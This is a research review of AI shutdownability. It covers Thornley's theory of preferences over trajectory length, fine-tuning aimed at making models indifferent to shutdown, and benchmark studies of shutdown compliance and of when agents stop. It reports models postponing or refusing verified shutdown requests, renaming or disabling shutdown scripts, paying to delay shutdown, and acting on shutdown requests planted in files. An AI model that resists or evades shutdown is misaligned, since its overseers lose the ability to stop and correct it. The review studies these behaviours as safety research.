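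POST avoids this by making preferences incomplete. Thornley compares it to choosing between ice creams. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. Adding the chips improves the mint but doesn't create a preference for it over pistachio. For a POST agent, no improvement, however large, creates a preference between trajectories of different lengths.

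Thornley argues that in the real world no action guarantees a particular length, in reply to the objection that such an agent would choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of every length, and only the probabilities differ. Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown means making one fewer.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
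|---|---|---|
| Shutdown after one step | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) |
| Shutdown after two steps | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A POST agent compares the options separately at each trajectory length, and allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both rows. Resisting would mean giving up a paperclip to make the longer trajectory more likely. Thornley calls the unwillingness to make such trades Neutrality, and proves that it follows from POST and a few other conditions, one of which the ice cream wheel illustrates.

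Comparing row by row can be a mistake for ordinary agents. Suppose someone offers to protect your car for $10. You would rather have kept the money whether or not the windshield ends up smashed, but paying makes a smashed windshield less likely. Thornley answers that this matters because you prefer an intact windshield to a smashed one, whereas a POST agent has no corresponding preference for the longer trajectory.

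The proof covers only cases where resisting requires the agent to give something up. It also assumes that advanced agents will meet the other conditions, and Thornley and colleagues call the argument for this plausible but somewhat speculative. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance. In small experiments so far, Thornley and colleagues found little loss of performance, and *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports that agents trained this way were less likely to give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

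POST restricts preferences about trajectory length, not response length, so an agent can satisfy it and still prefer to give short answers or finish each task sooner. A per-token penalty therefore does not by itself threaten Neutrality. The risk arises when a training program treats the end of the task as the end of the agent's operation. A reward that consistently favors one length then trains the agent to choose that length every time, and by Thornley's definition, choosing this way is a preference between trajectory lengths.

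## Testing whether trained agents prefer to continue or stop

An agent that keeps running can usually get more of its task done. If it picks the longer of two trajectories or ignores a shutdown request, it may prefer to finish the task, it may prefer to keep running, or it may only be following a habit. How often it continues doesn't show which explanation is correct. Experiments are more informative when they penalize continuing or request shutdown after the task is done.

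### Training models to choose lengths at random

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to have no preference between shorter and longer trajectories. In a later version posted in June, they fine-tuned the language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt offered four options: the best and worst short trajectories and the best and worst long ones. Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave the long trajectories an average probability of 0.995, and Llama gave them 0.789.

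Thornley defines an agent as preferring what it reliably chooses, and by that definition Qwen preferred longer trajectories. But the longer trajectories also scored higher. In a sample prompt, the best long trajectory scores 4 points and the best short one scores 2, so a model that only maximized points would always pick the long one. The baseline figures therefore don't separate a preference for length from a preference for points.

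The fine-tuning used a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). The program presents the same situation 32 times, and the reward each time depends on the model's earlier choices:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i counts the presentations, k is the number of lengths available, and n is how many times the model has already chosen the length it now picks. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, c is the chosen trajectory's score, and m is the highest score available at that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of long trajectories, because the best long one now earns 4/4 and the best short one 2/2, both equal to 1.

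Suppose λ is 0.9 and the model has chosen the best long trajectory every time so far.

| Presentation | Reward for the best long trajectory | Reward for the best short trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 32 | 0.20 | 5.12 |

A model that always picks the same length averages about 0.50 per presentation, while one that picks each length with equal probability averages about 1.02. All the presentations look alike, so the model can't keep count and alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then take the best trajectory of that length.

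Both models learned this almost perfectly. On 500 prompts from task types not in the training set, Qwen's probability for the long trajectories fell to 0.487 and Llama's to 0.502, and both models almost never chose the worst trajectory of either length.

Cullen and colleagues also trained small agents to collect coins in grid-shaped mazes, where pressing a button postpones shutdown. They scored how evenly the agents chose between episode lengths, from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (an even split). Agents trained with PPO scored 0.75, and agents trained with A2C, another policy gradient method, scored 0.77. In new mazes, the PPO agents collected 11% more of the coins available at their chosen length than agents trained with an ordinary reward, and the A2C agents collected 18% more. The researchers suggest that choosing lengths at random helped prevent overfitting.

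### Paying to influence shutdown

A harder test is whether a model will give up points to make a longer trajectory more likely. Cullen and colleagues wrote 500 prompts with an option that shifts probability from early to late shutdown but lowers the score at every trajectory length. As in Thornley's paperclip example, this option raises the average score, so a model that maximized its average score would always choose it, while a neutral agent never would.

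| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of paying | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

DReST training roughly halved the probability of paying, although the training prompts had never involved uncertain shutdown times. Qwen's probability fell from above 0.5 to below it, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further, so the models were not just choosing more randomly, which would have moved both probabilities toward 0.5. In an earlier experiment, the prompt explicitly told a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that it could influence a human overseer, and the rate at which it did so fell from 91% to 47%.

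The trained models are still not fully neutral. Cullen and colleagues measured the probability of each answer directly instead of sampling answers. A program that always chose the most probable answer would pay on almost no prompts, but one that sampled at ordinary temperature would pay on 23% to 30% of them.

Three sets of control prompts varied how influencing shutdown would affect the score. Qwen favored it when it raised the score at every length, was close to indifferent when it had no effect on the score, and weakly disfavored it when it lowered the score. That is the right pattern, though a firmer rejection in the last case would be more reassuring. Llama overgeneralized, disfavoring influence over shutdown even when it would have raised the score at every length. It may have learned partly to avoid any option that affects shutdown, which could be a useful safeguard but isn't the same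 as lacking a preference between lengths.

These experiments rewarded the models for explicit choices between trajectory lengths. They show that such a reward can change those choices and that the change carries over to a related kind of choice. They don't show whether the effects of a per-token penalty or an averaging rule, which act on how models write responses, would spread to choices about shutdown.

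### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that neutral agents give up useful work. In the prompt where the best trajectories score 4 and 2, an agent that picks a length at random averages 3 points, and one that always picks the long trajectory averages 4. If the long trajectory were worth 100 points, the averages would be 51 and 100. Both agents would get a perfect score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness in either case, because it compares an agent only with the best possible result at the length it chose.

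Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that average points would better fit the ordinary meaning of usefulness. But to do well by that standard, an agent would have to prefer the longer trajectory, the preference they are trying to prevent. They rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense. Outside such puzzles, an agent can rarely choose the exact length of its trajectory, and a neutral agent would still work as well as it could at each length it might get. They plan to test this by measuring performance without adjusting for length. Until then, Thorstad's objection holds for explicit choices between lengths, and its importance for practical work is unknown.

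### Shutdown requests in the middle of a task

Thorstad also points out that an agent could prefer to continue and still stop on request, just as a dog on a walk would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Any test that asks a model to shut down therefore measures compliance, and a model that complies may or may not have preferred to continue.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest such test in *ShutdownMod*. They used 150 recordings of agents at work: 50 software repairs from SWE-benchVerified, 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions between developers and coding agents from SWE-chat. They cut each recording at ten points, inserted each of six shutdown requests at every point, and gave the results to seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials. In each trial, the model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the controlling program to check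 the request's signature.

The table shows the percentage of responses that did not comply. The researchers had earlier run a smaller version without signatures. They also planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the agents read during their tasks, and stopping in response to these requests was a mistake.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signatures | Stops on 32 planted requests |
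|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |

Distrust explains much of the highest non-compliance rate. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, and most of these came from Qwen. Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a recording to 2.9% for those near the end, largely because it called the request suspicious less often. When an agent can't verify who is asking, some of its resistance is caution. Fable 5 ignored many genuine requests when it couldn't check them, but it also ignored 31 of the 32 planted ones.

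Distrust can't explain the cases where an agent checked the signature and carried on anyway. These made up 60.8% of non-compliance on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. In one, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown but postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Across the three datasets, 26% to 34% of all non-compliant responses either put the task first or described it as nearly finished. Kimi also treated a token-budget warning to stop immediately as a reason to hurry to apply its fix.

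The stated reasons are weak evidence of motive, and on SWE-bench about half of the non-compliant responses gave none. Differences between the six requests are better evidence. A message that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three datasets. On SWE-chat the rate was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a direct order to stop. Cancellation removes the reason to finish the work, but an agent that valued running for its own sake would have as much reason to continue as before. The comparison is imperfect because the cancellation message didn't mention terminating the agent. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% at the start of the recordings to 1.2% at the end, and claims that the work was nearly done also became more common. This is how an agent that wanted to finish would behave. An agent that wanted as much operating time as possible would have more reason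 to resist at the start, when a shutdown would take away more of that time.

Biyani and colleagues note that an agent could pass their test by persuading its operator never to request a shutdown. They tested only goals given in the prompt, so the results don't rule out that agents would resist shutdown to pursue goals acquired in training. Models may also recognize the test. Two other language models estimated the probability that each transcript was an evaluation, and their estimates for the benchmark transcripts averaged 0.95 and 0.98. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79, about the same as genuine deployment transcripts.

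### Math problems and a shutdown script

Follow-up research on the problem-solving experiment that Thorstad discusses tried to remove the conflict between the task and shutdown. In the original experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen models used a command to fetch each math problem, until a message warned that using the command again would shut the model down. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 managed to answer more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

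Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar setup with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted Gemini as complying only if it immediately ran the shutdown command, so even an attempt to save completed answers counted as non-compliance. The table gives the share of 1,000 runs in which Gemini complied.

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning partway through the problems | 7% |
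| Same, with advance notice that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with shutdown explicitly taking priority over the problems | 100% |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown requested after it submits its answers | 100% |

When Gemini did not comply, it mentioned in its reasoning the need to finish the problems or keep its progress. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. The researchers conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance. The last condition best separates wanting to finish the task from wanting to keep running, because the model had nothing left to finish and no special instruction about priority. A strong desire to keep running should have appeared there. Telling the model it would be replaced didn't produce resistance either, although that condition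 also included the clear priority instruction.

In the comments, one critic replied that the models may have seen that avoiding shutdown would help them but cared more about following instructions. If so, clearer instructions suppress this reasoning without removing it, and longer training on long tasks could strengthen it. Another commenter answered that wanting to avoid shutdown in order to finish an assigned task is different from a general drive to survive. Both explanations fit the data, and in both the model resists shutdown as a means to another goal. Google DeepMind also does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation that this experiment is too noisy to detect. Gemini often suspected a trick as well. In 89% of the runs with advance notice where it failed to comply, it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

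### Choosing to leave a conversation

Some models will also end an interaction when nobody asks them to. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to leave: a tool they could call, a string they could output, and an automatic question asking whether they wanted to continue. When responding to real conversations from two public datasets, models left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and method.

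These figures are probably too high. The models were continuing conversations that other models had begun, which can raise the rate by up to four times. The inserted question also produced false positives in 22% of cases, and its results depended on which option came first. After correcting for the other models' transcripts and the false positives, Ensign and colleagues estimate true rates of 0.06% to 7%.

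In up to 13% of the real conversations, a model left without refusing the request, so leaving was not simply another form of refusal. Prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards made refusals rarer but departures more common. Models left mostly because of something in the conversation, such as abuse or harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake.

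If these choices express a preference, it is mainly about particular conversations. Models in the study weren't given a choice between shorter and longer conversations of the same kind, and they faced no penalty for leaving. Claude Opus 4's use of a similar tool in practice is even harder to interpret. Under its instructions, it should leave only as a last resort and after a clear warning, so how often it leaves partly reflects those instructions.

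### Agents that keep searching

Agents also have to decide when to stop working when there is no request or special exit. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required two facts, with a search tool and a limit of eight actions. In some runs the tool failed and returned paragraphs about unrelated questions. When the researchers asked about these results on a separate copy of the conversation, the agents called them useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions.

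Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When forced to answer there, it got 114 right. Smaller models also did better by stopping after five useless results. They succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered then, and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

Zhang and colleagues tested what the agents' stopping depended on by comparing decisions at the same step. They took the probability of answering when every result so far had been useless and subtracted the probability of answering when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. This difference should be positive if an agent stops because useless results accumulate, and zero if it stops based only on the number of steps taken. For the four open models, it ranged from −0.11 to −0.02. When the program forced an answer after five useless results, the difference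 rose to between +0.33 and +0.37, and success also improved.

When the prompt stated the limit, the three smallest models answered on the last permitted action. Doubling the limit from 8 to 16 moved their answers to the sixteenth action without improving success. They still answered on the last action when each search lost them 0.05 points and a right answer earned 1.

That last result nominally meets the willingness-to-pay standard, since the models gave up announced points to continue, but they may have expected another search to help or ignored the penalty. Testing a single penalty also can't show whether a larger one would have changed their behavior. Other small changes reversed the tendency to continue, though a stable preference should have withstood them. Adding a sentence that permitted answers from memory led Qwen3-8B to answer before it had seen any real result on 55% of questions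 where the tool would have recovered after three failures. Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing tool when its reasoning mode was on, compared with 11% when it was off.

The problem persisted in Search-R1, a search agent trained by reinforcement learning (PPO) partly on questions from the same collection. When its tool failed, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and kept searching until it reached the limit on 45%. It was no more likely to stop after a longer run of failures.

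*HESP* (2026) reports an even clearer failure to stop in agents that investigate computer security alerts. Llama-3.1-8B never reached a conclusion by itself and solved nothing. When a controlling program decided when to stop but the model still chose what to investigate, the model's success rate was 0.861, so it had been collecting adequate evidence even when it failed to stop.

### Coding agents with no deadline

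In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) studied agents that wrote programs to play games, including a private dungeon game, StarCraft II and Civilization. The agents had no stated budget or deadline and could choose when to stop. Across 1,110 sessions in 19 games, two things predicted when they stopped. If an agent's own tests showed that it had solved the game, it usually did some final polishing and ended the session. Otherwise, it tended to stop after producing and reading a typical amount of text, which depended mainly on the model.

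Huang and Xiao call this amount an effective transcript budget. It ranged from 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6-sol. For six of the seven models with enough data from several games, the median stopping points in different games were within a factor of 1.15 of each other. Individual sessions varied much more, typically by a factor of two or three. For seven of ten models, the budget and the agent's evidence together predicted new sessions better than the budget alone.

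There were exceptions. GPT-6-astra solved the games quickly, and all 14 of its natural stops came after it had seen evidence of success, so they gave no evidence of a budget. Some of GPT-5.6-sol's Civilization sessions ran for up to sixteen times its usual amount. Huang and Xiao can't rule out that part of the difference between models came from the programs that ran the agents, which differed between companies. They present the budget as a way to predict stopping and don't claim that the models contain such a quantity.

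Length incentives in training might produce a model-specific amount of text, but so might the typical length of the sessions a model was trained on, instructions in its agent program, or a growing tendency to write concluding remarks as a transcript gets longer. Huang and Xiao didn't vary the training, so their results can't distinguish these causes.

### Habit or preference

The coding agents' budget seems to work like a limit on how long they persist without success. They stopped early when they solved a game early, but some kept working for hours, so they don't seem to want either long or short sessions in general. Nobody has offered these agents points to stop sooner or later, so the evidence can't show whether they would give anything up to keep to the budget.

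Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of the experiments, and its failure to stop seems to be a habit tied to using tools rather than a general preference for continuing. It never concluded a security investigation, and it rarely stopped searching when its tool failed. A general preference for continuing should also have made it likely to pay to postpone shutdown in Cullen and colleagues' test, where paying also raised its average score. Before DReST training, however, its average probability of paying was only 0.418. The comparison is rough, because that test is a multiple-choice question and the other two are long interactions with tools.

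In the shutdown studies, agents sometimes renamed or disabled the script that would have stopped them, which suggests something more purposeful than habit. They seem to have done this to pursue the task. They complied once the task was finished or clearly less important, which is hard to explain if they valued operating time for itself. These results don't rule out such a preference in some settings, and *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) rightly warns that even a direct choice to keep running doesn't establish a motive.

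### A test that would link length training to choice

All these studies measure finished models, whose training differed in many ways. To learn whether length incentives create preferences about operating time, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ only in the incentive, then offer each copy the same choices. Literature searches found no study that does both, though a few do part of this.

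Among training studies, *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It trained a model to correct its own images over several rounds and to output DONE to stop. Two runs used the same starting model, prompts and random seed but different rewards for stopping. In one, DONE on a wrong image lost 0.5 points and DONE on a correct image earned nothing extra, so stopping was worthwhile only if the image was certain to be correct. The other run added a bonus for a correct DONE and a penalty for editing an image that was already correct. In that run the model stopped too early, outputting DONE on 112 wrong images, and final accuracy fell from 82 to 79. The reward caused the difference in stopping, but the study didn't test whether it affected any choice outside the image task.

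Other work trains or measures attitudes to shutdown directly. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that treat their continued operation as worth preserving, and found that the behavior carried over to interactive scenarios about shutdown and replacement, but the training examples taught that attitude directly. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* cites a 2023 finding by Perez and colleagues that models expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown after more RLHF. Length bias in the reward model is one conceivable cause, but RLHF changes so much else that the finding is only weak evidence that length bias is responsible.

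A per-token penalty is a better starting point for the missing experiment than GRPO's averaging rule, which pushes the lengths of right and wrong answers in opposite directions. If training with the penalty creates a general preference for doing less, the penalized copy should choose shorter operation more often than the copy trained without it, and a third copy trained with a small reward per token should choose it less often. The researchers would compare checkpoints with equal accuracy so that differences in ability don't affect the choices.

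Each copy would then choose between, say, 10 and 100 further steps of operation before shutdown, with 6 points for either. In some prompts the longer option would score 5 instead of 6, and in others the shorter one would. A prompt in *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) could be adapted to test graded penalties. It offers 1, 2 or 3 points, but choosing 3 also brings a period of shutdown, whose length the experimenter can vary. If a copy gives up the extra point only when the shutdown is long, its choices are at least sensitive to how much operating time it would lose.

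The prompts would also have to separate operating time from response length, since a model trained to be brief might pick any option that contains the word "short". One way is to pair short answers with late shutdown and long answers with early shutdown. Swapping the order of the options would guard against the position effects that Ensign and colleagues found. The experiment would need a copy of the model rewarded directly for choosing longer operation. If the test can't detect a preference in that copy, a negative result for the penalized copy would be only weak evidence that it has no preference.

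| Difference between the penalized copy and its twin | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Shorter responses, but the same choices | A writing habit |
| Chooses shorter responses, but not earlier shutdown | A preference limited to responses |
| Chooses earlier shutdown only when the scores are equal | A tie-breaking tendency |
| Gives up points for earlier shutdown | A preference about operating time, if the controls rule out confusion |

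The experiment could easily miss a small effect, so a null result would not rule out a slight preference. Across five training seeds, Cullen and colleagues' results for the costly choice had a standard deviation of 0.041 for Qwen and 0.068 for Llama. With five seeds for each copy and similar variation, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.026 for Qwen and 0.043 for Llama, so the experiment could reliably detect only a shift in probability well above 0.05 for Qwen or 0.09 for Llama. DReST training moved the same measure by 0.32 for Qwen and 0.19 for Llama, and an effect half that size would probably be visible.
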